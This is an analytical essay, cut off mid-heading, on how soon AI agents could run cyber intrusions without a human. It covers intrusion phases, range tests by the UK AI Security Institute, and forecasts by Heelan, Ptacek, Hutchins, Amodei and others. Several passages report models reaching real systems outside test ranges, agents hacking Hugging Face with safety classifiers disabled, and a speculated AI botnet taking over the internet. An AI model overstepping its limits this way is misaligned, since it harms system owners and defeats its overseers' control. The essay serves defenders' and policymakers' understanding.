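# Why security practitioners disagree about when AI will run cyber intrusions on its own

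## What an intrusion involves and what "autonomous" means here

A cyber intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with the work the intruder does inside it to reach a goal. Until recently, people did nearly all of that work themselves, using scripts and tools to speed up the tedious parts. A large language model connected to the right software can now act as an agent, which carries out a task of many steps, uses other programs and adapts to what it finds. Attackers have started using such agents for parts of real operations.

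Experienced practitioners disagree about how soon AI agents will carry out entire intrusions without a human operator. In the spring of 2026, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational". In November, Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) described an operation with no human in the loop at any stage. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an "attack" can mean breaking into a neglected web server or staying undetected inside a bank for a year. An AI system that can do the first may be nowhere near able to do the second.

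### One intrusion, phase by phase

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a widely used public catalogue of attacker behaviour that sorts what intruders do into fifteen goals. Seven phases are enough to follow the invented example used here, in which someone has paid an intruder to copy a medical pump maker's drawings of a pump it has not yet announced. The company has 600 employees, nine of them in the IT department.

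The intruder starts with reconnaissance from outside, learning what the company runs, who has access to what, and where the valuable things are. Job adverts, staff profiles and the company's internet-facing machines reveal much of this. At this stage, a human operator mostly has to decide when to stop looking and which way in to try first. The information may be out of date, and clumsy scanning can alert the defenders. Reconnaissance continues after entry, when MITRE calls it "discovery" and describes the intruder as "trying to figure out your environment".

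Intruders generally get in by logging in with someone else's account or by exploiting a software flaw. Logging in is common. CSIS reports that 82 percent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that many succeed through stolen or leaked passwords. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to give the attacker unauthorized control. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not know about, while an n-day is one the vendor has already disclosed or patched but that is still open on some machines. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. To use an n-day, an intruder has to act before the company patches it, and published exploits do not always work. After the October 2026 patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days,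 and most of them did nothing.

At the pump company, the operator has to choose between a stolen password and an exploit against the remote-access server, and decide whether this victim is worth using a zero-day on. The exploit may fail because the server runs a slightly different version of the software. It may also crash the server, which would lead an administrator to investigate.

Suppose the password works and belongs to someone in purchasing. The intruder now wants that person's laptop to run a program that takes instructions from outside. The program has to get past endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each machine that records behaviour, raises alerts and can stop a program. The intruder decides what to run and how much risk of detection to accept, usually without knowing how the company has configured its EDR.

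Alerts help defenders only if someone acts on them. In August 2026 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, published the results of an exercise in which its team of authorised attackers used the same plan against two infrastructure organisations at once. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation disconnected the infected machines within 20 minutes, and once within two. The other organisation's security team never reacted, because the real alerts were lost among thousands of false ones. CISA's team still reached the most sensitive systems at both. Monitoring therefore varies in effectiveness, and disconnecting a few machines quickly may not remove the intruder.

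An account in purchasing cannot open engineering drawings, so the operator next needs to gain more privileges. The operator can search for a carelessly stored administrator password or try a second exploit on the laptop. Wrong password guesses can lock accounts, and a failed exploit can freeze the laptop and send its owner to the help desk. Even success leaves a trace, because administrators do not normally log in from a purchasing laptop at three in the morning.

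The intruder then moves from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, a step called lateral movement. There is no map to follow, many server names are abbreviations that only a few employees still understand, and the drawings may be on a file server, in a cloud service, or in both, with one copy a year old. The intruder has to choose each next machine on partial evidence, and each one may have its own EDR. Many failures at this stage are mundane, such as spending a week on the wrong server.

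The intruder also has to keep access, which can be lost when a laptop restarts or a password expires. This means setting up other ways back in and deciding how many, because each additional one makes the operation harder to shut down but easier to detect. If the engineers won't finish the drawings until March, the intruder may have to wait quietly for two months, and in that time a routine update or a replacement laptop can cut off all access.

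To reach the goal, the operator picks out the right files and copies them to a machine outside the network. The operator judges which revision is current, how much to move at a time, and when to leave. A large transfer draws attention, and an outdated drawing is useless to the client. An extortion gang in the same network would instead lock the company's files and demand payment, and it would care much less about being noticed.

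Security people often say that attackers have the easier job. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the usual reason: an attacker needs one exploitable flaw, while defenders must secure every asset, entry point and stage. That is a fair description of getting in, but the odds shift toward defenders once the attacker is inside. CSIS points out that when an attack chains several exploits together, each one gives defenders a chance to uncover the attacker. The same is true of each phase of an intrusion.

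Being able to retry a failed phase can greatly raise an intruder's chance of success. Suppose each of the seven phases succeeds 90% of the time. The whole intrusion then succeeds about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If the intruder can retry each failed phase once at the same odds, each phase succeeds 99% of the time and the whole intrusion about 93% of the time. An intruder gets that second try only if nobody reacted to the first. These figures are invented, and real phases are not independent, so the example only illustrates the effect of a retry.

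### Taking the operator away

An autonomous intrusion is one in which people choose the goal and start the system, and the AI makes every later decision. People may pick the victim, pay for the computing and build the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. If they choose the next machine, approve an exploit or point out that the agent has copied the wrong file after the system starts, the intrusion is not autonomous. The breaches of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 do not meet this definition. According to CSIS, the lone operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work far faster but still directed every stage. The definition does not depend on skill, so an agent that sets off many alarms is still autonomous if nobody steered it.

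The same model may get stuck in one harness and complete an intrusion in another, although people tend to talk as if the model alone were the attacker. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that assessments should cover the model together with its harness, its tools and its freedom to act, and that testing models in isolation understates the risk. Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in selling cyber defence, but the point is sound.

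### Four cases

A date for autonomous intrusion means little until the forecaster says what kind of victim they have in mind. Four cases, each harder than the one before, cover most of what practitioners argue about:

1. Unattended exploitation of a disclosed flaw on many websites.
2. Unattended takeover of a small, unmonitored network.
3. Unattended intrusion into a monitored organisation of the attacker's choosing.
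4. A long, covert presence in a hardened organisation.

The first case is an opportunistic intrusion, an attack on whichever victims turn out to be vulnerable. It needs little beyond the early phases, and failure matters little because the attacker can always try another website. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 16 November, provides evidence that attackers have already carried out such intrusions with AI. Google says the attack tools now in circulation "trade stealth for velocity" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). That trade suits case 1 well but cases 3 and 4 poorly. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents, with or without a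 person directing them, and that it believes none of the weaknesses involved were new.

In the second case the agent has to get through the later phases too, but nobody is watching, so it can fail and try again. The evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers or defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one with 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already access.

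During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test range. In most of these incidents the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

If somebody at the pump company reads the alerts, it belongs to the third case, a targeted intrusion, in which the attacker wants one particular organisation and cannot switch to an easier one. Retrying becomes risky here because one noticed mistake can end the operation.

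The newest result falls between cases 2 and 3. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-secured range in every completed run, without human help and with no deliberately planted route. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range ran automated endpoint protection but had no security team or incident response, and that a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is strong evidence about defences that run by themselves, but no evidence about what happens when a person sees the alert and starts disconnecting machines from the network.

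Case 4 adds a longer stay and a hardened target. A hardened target is a system with current patches and protections that make flaws hard to exploit, and it usually has monitoring as well. An intruder who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has to go unnoticed through staff changes, software updates and occasional searches for intruders. Range runs are far too short to measure this. According to Zorz's figures, the slower of the two successful models on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours, and its task ended once it recovered one administrator's credential.

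By November 2026, then, the first case had turned up in real attacks and the second in tests. Most of the argument is about the third and fourth, and forecasts for those turn on five questions:

- Does skill at finding bugs carry over to running an intrusion, where there is often no automatic check on whether a step was the right one?
- How often does an AI-written exploit work at the first try on a hardened target, without a crash that gives it away?
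- Can an agent get past EDR and the people who read its alerts?
- Can an agent learn a network it has never seen, and hold a long operation together until it reaches the goal?
- What does an attacker gain by removing the human operator, if keeping one person at the keyboard costs little?

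## Who expects autonomous intrusion soon and who does not

Very few people who publicly debate autonomous intrusion have given a date for it. Those who have include a threat analyst at the security company Armis, the chief executive of Anthropic and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Nearly everyone else says "soon", "not yet" or "in the near future". Most also don't make clear which of the four cases they mean, from neglected websites (case 1) to a long covert stay in a hardened organisation (case 4).

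### Soon, or already here

In October 2025, Heather Adkins (a security executive at Google), Gadi Evron (who runs the AI security company Knostic) and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* on the Schneier on Security blog. They wrote that AI agents could already link the stages of an operation and "hack autonomously, at computer speeds and scale". They also thought agents could carry out attacks to a government's specifications, including a requirement to avoid detection. This second claim concerns cases 3 and 4.

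Most of their evidence came from bug-finding. The AI company XBOW had topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, which pays people for reporting flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 of them. Seven teams in a US government contest had found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. The closest example to a whole intrusion came from Anthropic, which reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to get into networks, choose what to steal and decide how much to demand. The three expected the most skilled humans to keep an edge for now, and they called their future scenarios speculative. Their most useful point was that an agent needs to beat people at only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be worth using. Speed or scale alone would be enough for case 1.

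Schneier sounded much calmer in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, an article prompted by the same Anthropic report. He asked whether anyone could tell an AI to break into a particular network and have it succeed, and said early results were "not zero, but they're not great". Overall, he said, he was not worried. The two statements are more compatible than they first appear, because the essay was about what agents were achieving against at least some targets, while his answer to Transformer was about breaking into a specific network.

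In January 2026, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, by exploit developer Sean Heelan, advised readers to start assuming that tokens, the chunks of text that models process, will soon matter more than staff. A group's ability to write exploits, break into networks and remain there would be limited by how many tokens it can get through rather than how many hackers it employs. The claim therefore extends as far as case 4. Heelan based this view on experiments, but they covered only exploit-writing. For work inside a live network, where one wrong action can end the intrusion, Heelan said that "we have to speculate". The advice was partly a precaution, since preparing unnecessarily is better than being caught unprepared.

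Michael Freeman, head of threat intelligence at Armis, made a bolder forecast. He told SecurityWeek that by mid-2026 at least one major global enterprise would fall to a breach "caused or significantly advanced by" a fully autonomous AI system, with a single operator pointing a swarm of agents at the target. This is case 3. The forecast is hard to score because "significantly advanced by" also covers breaches that people mostly ran. If agents must make every decision for a breach to count, the deadline passed without a clear example.

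Two months later, in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, published on 25 August 2026, Richard Werner argued that autonomous intrusion had already happened. He described an intrusion into a major AI infrastructure platform as autonomous from start to finish. Investigators can check this claim against logs because it concerns a past event.

The same month, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* warned, in the reporter's words, that companies had only "a short window" before models capable of end-to-end attacks reached malicious hands. The security leaders in the article were discussing what to buy. Evan Peña of Armadin described executives overwhelmed by the number of products. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace said security teams were stuck on defining what counts as an AI risk, and Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks had heard from companies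 struggling with agent permissions and accountability. Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai complained that AI labs were promising an "easy button" for defence that does not exist. All four seem to assume that autonomous attacks are coming, but none said when, and all work for companies that sell security.

### What the agencies forecast

Official statements have become more urgent over the past 18 months, though they rarely refer to autonomous intrusion as defined here. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end *advanced* attacks were unlikely before 2027. The word "advanced" limits the judgment to something like cases 3 and 4, and no publicly known attack has clearly contradicted it yet.

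In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a rare joint warning. They expected the danger within months and not years, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*. The warning was about the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats in general, so it could come true even if a human operator were behind every attack.

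In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* gave a more specific date, warning of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. "AI-powered" could again include attacks run by a person. On 1 December, the agency's Peter Haigh published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* after the two OpenAI models succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Haigh was responding to a capability shown in a test, and the advice would be sound in any of the four cases.

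### The doubters

Marcus Hutchins has more operational experience than most people in this debate. He stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, helped dismantle several large botnets (networks of hijacked machines under one controller), and is now a threat researcher at the security company Expel. Within five months, he gave two rather different reasons for doubting that autonomous intrusion will come soon.

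In an April 2026 interview that Scholes (2026) wrote up for Expel in *AI malware*, Hutchins argued that language models have no model of the world and only simulate reasoning, which "caps out at a certain level". He added that an autonomous attack needs a good deal of surrounding software, which someone would have to build and make available to others. The first argument holds up poorly given what models have since done on test networks. As for the second, such software is now available. In November the NCSC named six "agentic offensive frameworks", including Artex and Cairn, that were designed for authorised testing but that attackers had adopted, as Martin reported for The Record.

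By September, Hutchins was basing his argument mostly on what attackers need. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), on his MalwareTech blog, he pointed out that self-spreading attacks go back to the Morris worm of 1988, which reached a tenth of the internet within a day. Ransomware gangs still work by hand to get from the first machine to control of the network. But he thinks the routes are so similar across networks that a simple script could probably handle them, and that gangs haven't automated this because they already succeed without it. He also cited Claude Mythos Preview's failures on AISI's undefended range in April.

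These two points are in tension. If a script could take over most company networks, case 2 is easy and case 3 may be easier than it looks. The failures on the range suggest that the middle part of an intrusion is harder than he allows, or at least was in April. Newer models have since done much better on a harder network. His doubt about whether criminals have any reason to switch still holds.

A reply on the blog flyingpenguin, *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, accepted Hutchins's advice to defenders but objected to his reasoning. Hutchins relied on figures from the security company CrowdStrike for how fast intruders move from their first machine (29 minutes on average in 2025), but dismissed its figure of an 89 percent rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries, even though both come from the same data and press release. The objection is fair, but Hutchins's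 main complaint was that CrowdStrike had not shown that AI caused the faster times, which had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT existed. Axios quoted the 89 percent figure as a sign of urgency, while CSIS quoted it to make the opposite point, that most of those attacks used familiar methods.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, has mostly challenged claims about what attackers already do with AI. Several corporate security chiefs had sent him an MIT Sloan paper whose title said that 80 percent of ransomware attacks now used AI, as proof that he was wrong to play down AI's role. According to Intel 471, he reviewed the paper in November 2025 and found so many errors that its authors took it offline. One of the gangs it linked to AI, Conti, had broken up before ChatGPT came out. Beaumont's critique discredited the 80 percent figure, but it is little evidence of what agents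 will be able to do in 2027.

Some of the caution in Transformer's article concerns a different question. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, said we are far from a standalone model that does "its own thing" without a human giving it a purpose. An autonomous intrusion does not require such a model, because people still choose the goal. John Halstead, a researcher at the Centre for Governance of AI and not a security practitioner, was talking about case 4, with power grids and nuclear sites in mind. He said the ability to get into the most secure systems was "very close to AGI", meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task.

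The CSIS analysis, written by Jiwon Lim, a former intern in its technology programme, draws on vendors' reports. Lim worried mainly that defenders and policymakers would prepare for the wrong threat, an agent launching a zero-day exploit at critical infrastructure. Lim considered the mostly AI-run espionage campaign in Anthropic's disputed 2025 report significant but rare.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, vice president of threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, rejects the story that AI hacking will lead to the end of the world, but he may not be sceptical about autonomous intrusions. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on the "magical thinking" that runs from AI hacking everything, to AI controlling everything, to AI killing everyone. He also said that the summer's break-ins by models under test deserve to be taken seriously. According to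 Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), some researchers consider it increasingly plausible that an AI could break away to pursue its own agenda. Neither his view nor theirs implies a particular date for an autonomous attack on a monitored bank.

### Amodei's botnet and Ciaran Martin's objection

The warning that annoyed security professionals most came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a September 2026 essay. He wrote that within six to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of AI agents "could be capable" of seizing the whole internet and holding on to it through a lasting botnet (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He also urged the industry to let safety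 measures catch up (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures*, 2026).

According to Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Amodei seems to have extrapolated from an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents did this during a pre-release hacking test, with their safety classifiers switched off.

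Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, replied on his Substack that Amodei's botnet scenario "is not a credible warning". He objected that Amodei does not explain how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. He also criticised the heads of AI companies for presenting rogue AI behaviour as inevitable and issuing dire warnings with little transparency.

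The easiest gap to fill, at least in part, is how the exploitation would work. Fast-spreading worms are not new. According to MalwareTech, the SQL Slammer worm of 2003 reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes, and WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers through one flaw in a common file-sharing protocol. But each worm could infect only machines with the flaw it exploited. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the mobile security company iVerify, told Sabin that the internet runs on too many different technologies for a single takeover to make much sense. Rahul Madduluri, technology chief at the security company Doppel, offered a partial answer, which is that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Researchers at the company Calif have also used AI models to help build a worm that could spread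 through WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on anything, which suggests how one very large part of the internet, though far from all of it, might be compromised.

It is harder to explain how AI agents would persist and escape. Even the Emotet botnet, which had infected 1.6 million systems, was taken down in January 2021. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that an AI swarm would be easier to stop than an ordinary botnet, because hijacked machines cost their controller almost nothing while agents need models and computing power. A commercial provider can cut the agents off, and an attacker using an open model has to pay for the hardware. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a related point in reply to a former Anthropic employee who feared that models would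 copy themselves across the internet. Tait said Anthropic's most capable models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist only in data centres.

Tait's argument holds for the largest models, but attackers have alternatives. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen malicious users move to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Agents in a data centre could also write a conventional worm, which needs no AI on the infected machines.

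Martin is right that Amodei has not given anyone enough detail to check, though the danger could still be real. Because Amodei wrote "could be capable", September 2027 may pass without proving him right or wrong. Greg Notch, technology chief at Expel, made the complaint about missing steps more rudely, calling the scenario "far-fetched". Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, makes a weaker prediction that avoids most of this criticism. He expects only that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions could cause meaningful disruption, a claim that can be defended without explaining how AI would take over the internet.

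### Which doubts events have overtaken

Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, found that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack, but that finding is out of date. In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had reportedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites for a reported $50. In November, Google described a fully automated operation.

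On 22 September, Martin of The Record wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen to match. Only two months later, the NCSC said organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks. Artex was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. The NCSC added that these frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but that this may change if their developers start to care about stealth.

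### Why they see different things

Exploit developers such as Heelan work on the part of an intrusion that is easiest to test. They can run a model against their own copy of a program, count the successes, then spend more and count again. Progress looks fast to them, so it is natural for them to expect that AI will become able to do the rest of an intrusion too.

Threat analysts look at what criminals have installed and paid for. Hutchins has had access to the source code and servers of some of the largest criminal operations, which he notes few people ever see. AI looks optional to him because criminals can already rent almost everything as a service, including access to corporate networks. The weakness of this view is that it lags behind events. In early September he wrote that he saw no widespread use of AI in hands-on attacks, but the rise that the NCSC later described was just beginning.

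Incident responders see only the intrusions that somebody noticed, and they recognise AI use by the traces careless attackers leave. Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, looks for emojis in the comments of malicious code, and Hutchins once used them to identify the exact model a state-backed group had used. An attacker who deletes the comments avoids being identified this way. Some of the evidence that AI-assisted attacks are loud and clumsy may therefore reflect which ones get caught. AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do, but not what attackers do with open models that run elsewhere.

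Red teamers should be the best placed to judge case 3, because their job is to break into monitored companies with permission. But the two people in the Axios article who run offensive security companies, Peña and Antani, talked about products and fundamentals and made no forecast.

Financial interests also influence the debate, but they don't reliably predict which side someone takes. Vendors profit from alarm. ESET announced PromptLock as the "first AI-powered ransomware", and the trade press wrote about it for weeks before it turned out to be a New York university's research project that nobody had used in an attack. Sceptics have commercial interests too. Hutchins and Notch both work for Expel, which sells monitoring services, and Hutchins's criticism of rivals that replace human analysts with AI suits the company. But he also wrote that firms rely on monitoring as a substitute for securing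 their networks, which doesn't help Expel sell monitoring. Guerrero-Saade's employer sells AI-based endpoint protection and would profit from a panic he is trying to calm.

### The same people, sorted by case

The table lists the main claims, with the question on which each one mostly depends.

| Who and when | Claim | Case | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adkins, Evron and Schneier, October 2025 | Agents already hack autonomously | All four, with evidence mainly from bug-finding | Does skill at finding bugs carry over? |
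| Schneier in Transformer, autumn 2025 | Agents told to break into a given network do poorly | 2 and 3 | Can an agent learn an unfamiliar network? |
| Heelan, January 2026 | Tokens will soon limit attackers more than staff numbers do | 3 and 4, partly speculative | Does skill at finding bugs carry over? |
| Freeman, forecast for mid-2026 | A major enterprise falls to autonomous AI | 3 | Can an agent get past EDR and the people behind it? |
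| CSIS, spring 2026 | Autonomous attacks are largely aspirational | Mainly 3 and 4 | Can an agent finish a long operation without a person checking its work? |
| Hutchins, September 2026 | Most attackers have no need of AI agents | 2 and 3 | What does removing the operator gain? |
| Guerrero-Saade, September 2026 | AI doom does not follow from AI hacking | None | None of the five |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm could take over the internet by September 2027 | 1 on a vast scale, plus persistence | Do exploits work across very different systems, and can the botnet survive? |
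| Ciaran Martin, September 2026 | Amodei's warning is not credible | The same | The same |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 | 3 and 4 | Can an agent get past EDR and the people behind it? |

On case 1, practitioners disagree about little except how much AI adds. Hutchins would say that worms were doing this decades ago. The NCSC thinks AI adds more because, compared with attackers who lack them, agents work faster, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from failures. Both think ordinary security measures stop most such attacks.

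The capability question in Case 2 looks nearly settled. Schneier's "not great" was a fair description in autumn 2025, and Hutchins's reading of the April range test was perhaps fair too, but neither fits the latest results. Hutchins may still be right on the separate question of whether criminals will bother to use the capability.

The disagreement over case 3 is partly about how quickly defenders respond to alerts, though the public debate doesn't quite reflect this. Optimists about defence tend to assume that a noisy agent gets caught. Hutchins is sceptical about AI but also scathing about defenders. He describes organisations that receive correct alerts and then take time, sometimes days, to decide what to do, and he thinks an average human attacker can easily act faster than that. If he is right, an agent may not need stealth against many monitored companies if it is fast enough. The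 date for case 3 would then depend on how quickly each victim reacts, so a single date for all of them would mean little.

Nobody in the table has given a date by which an agent will keep a covert foothold in a hardened organisation for months. Heelan comes closest to predicting it but warns that this part is speculation. The NCSC gives only a period in which not to expect it.

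## Whether skill at finding bugs carries over to running intrusions

Heelan's reason for treating work inside a live network as speculation concerns which parts of an intrusion an attacker can accomplish with computing power. The forecasts for cases 3 and 4 depend heavily on whether he is right.

### What computing power can buy

Heelan calls a task that attackers can buy in this way "industrialised", and he sets two conditions for it. An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which requires an environment to work in, suitable tools, and enough judgement to try new approaches as spending increases. It also needs a verifier, which is a fast, accurate and fully automatic check of whether its attempt worked.

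Exploit-writing meets both conditions. The attacker installs a copy of the program and lets the agent try things on it. A working exploit allows something that should be impossible, so the verifier only has to check whether it happened. In Heelan's experiment on a small JavaScript interpreter, the verifier checked for a network connection that the interpreter cannot normally make. As he set harder tasks, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and his budget ran out before the models stopped improving. Bug-finding seems to work the same way. Heelan cites OpenAI's Aardvark project, which reported finding more and better bugs as it used more tokens.

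Heelan's experiments measured only what additional tokens achieve in offline search, where an agent tries solutions on the attacker's own copy of a system and a failure wastes only computing time. Much of an intrusion needs live search, which means trying solutions inside the victim's network, where a single mistake can end the operation if it is noticed. Heelan names four tasks of this kind: getting in through an exploit, moving between machines, keeping access, and stealing data. An agent can't work out the whole solution beforehand, because some of the information it needs exists only in the victim's network.

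### Ptacek's case for agents as bug-hunters

Two months after Heelan, Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, made a stronger claim about the offline half. He wrote in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026) that "you can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research." He expected agents to take over most such research within months.

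He argues that a model's training already covers huge amounts of source code, every documented type of flaw, and the known ways of exploiting each. Finding a flaw mostly means recognising one of those types and then working out whether an attacker's input can reach it. Both are search problems, the result is easy to test, and an agent doesn't get bored.

Ptacek's example is a procedure that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described to him. Carlini has a model search a project for flaws repeatedly, starting from a different source file each time, and then check each of its reports in a separate run. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100 percent. Changing the starting file matters because repeated runs otherwise tend to settle on the same few ideas.

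In the most original part of the essay, Ptacek argues that a shortage of expert attackers has protected a great deal of software. People who could break into anything spent months on browsers, because a browser exploit was worth the effort, and left printers and routers alone. Agents remove the shortage, so attackers can "just aim at everything", including equipment in regional banks and hospitals that someone has to patch in person.

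Ptacek predicts a supply of working zero-days but doesn't describe what an intruder does after getting in. Readers who take the essay as a forecast of autonomous intrusion have to add the rest of the argument themselves. The essay directly supports case 1, because opportunistic attackers already aim at everything.

### The replies

Ptacek's forecast for open-source projects has held up well. He expected that maintainers, who had complained for 18 months about worthless AI-written reports, would soon face a steady supply of real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, ended its bug bounty in February 2026 because of the worthless reports. By October, his *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) described a large volume of high-quality reports. He also called AI "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding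 security context".

Curl's experience with Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software illustrates his point. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is unusually well audited, so this is a hard test, but it still exposes a weakness in the idea of an automatic verifier. A program can check whether another program crashed, but it is harder to check automatically whether an attacker could use the crash, because that depends on how people run the software.

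Several replies to Ptacek accepted that agents find flaws but disputed how much that helps attackers. In *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, the blogger Jericho agreed with Ptacek about the direction of change but questioned its speed. Some of that doubt came from trying ChatGPT "a couple years ago", when it invented every flaw it reported and even some of the files. Newer models have made that test obsolete. Jericho argues more convincingly that most hacking doesn't need advanced zero-days. Red teamers regularly use familiar methods to reach the domain controller, the server that manages accounts for a whole Windows network. If so, making zero-days easier to find would do little to help most intruders.

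Louis Nyffenegger, who runs a training company, argued in PentesterLab (2026) that agents help defenders more than attackers, because exploits against well-protected software chain several flaws and a defender can break the chain by fixing any one of them. This advantage depends on defenders actually fixing flaws. On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than in early September, by VulnCheck's count. The ledger is incomplete, and VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, but even that equals only about 1% of the number of findings.

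Nyffenegger also pointed out that teams who sell exploits work in secret, often on networks with no internet connection, so they can't use the best hosted models. This limits those teams, but not every attacker. Otto reports that the automated system Google described in November used frontier models as well as locally hosted ones.

The newsletter The Reformed Analyst objected that finding bugs was never the difficult part, since security teams already had more findings than they could sort and fix. That argument applies to defenders, whereas an attacker can ignore almost all of those findings and needs only one flaw that works on the intended victim. The attacker still has to know what the victim runs to choose that flaw.

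### The arithmetic of trying again

Offline and live search differ greatly even when the agent's skill is the same. All the figures in this part are invented for illustration.

Suppose a mediocre agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try. Working offline with plenty of tokens, it can try 100 times. The chance that every try fails is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the agent looks excellent because it succeeds 99.4% of the time.

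If each action an agent takes inside a network carries a 1% chance that somebody notices and throws the agent out, its chance of surviving 100 actions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the risk per action falls to 0.1%, that chance rises to 90%. An attacker who wants to stay for 1,000 actions needs a risk of 0.01% per action to get the same 90%.

Real live search combines the two, because the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught. If *p* is the chance of success on each try, and *d* is the chance that a failed try gets the agent thrown out, then the chance of succeeding before being caught is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). With *p* at 5% and no limit on the number of tries, it works out like this:

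| Chance that a failed try ends the operation | Chance of succeeding first |
|---|---|
| 0% (the attacker's own copy) | almost 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% (one try only) | 5% |

So the same agent can be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how the victim reacts. The formula also shows one way that bug-finding skill could carry over. If *p* rises from 5% to 50% and the chance that someone notices a failed try stays at 10%, the chance of success goes from 34% to 91%. A more capable agent needs fewer tries, so it makes fewer noticeable mistakes even if it has learned nothing about stealth.

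An attacker can also get retries by changing victims. With 100 independent victims and a 5% chance of breaching each, the chance of breaching at least one is again 99.4%, and the attacker should expect about five breaches. The risk to any one chosen victim is still 5%. This is why agents that would be nearly useless for a targeted intrusion, such as stealing the pump drawings for a client, can still make opportunistic intrusions routine.

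Real victims are less independent than this. If two companies run the same version of the same server, an exploit will usually work on both or neither. The agent's attempts are also linked, since if it lacks a necessary idea, a thousand more attempts may not help. Both effects make the outcome more all-or-nothing than the percentages suggest.

### How firm the line is between offline and live

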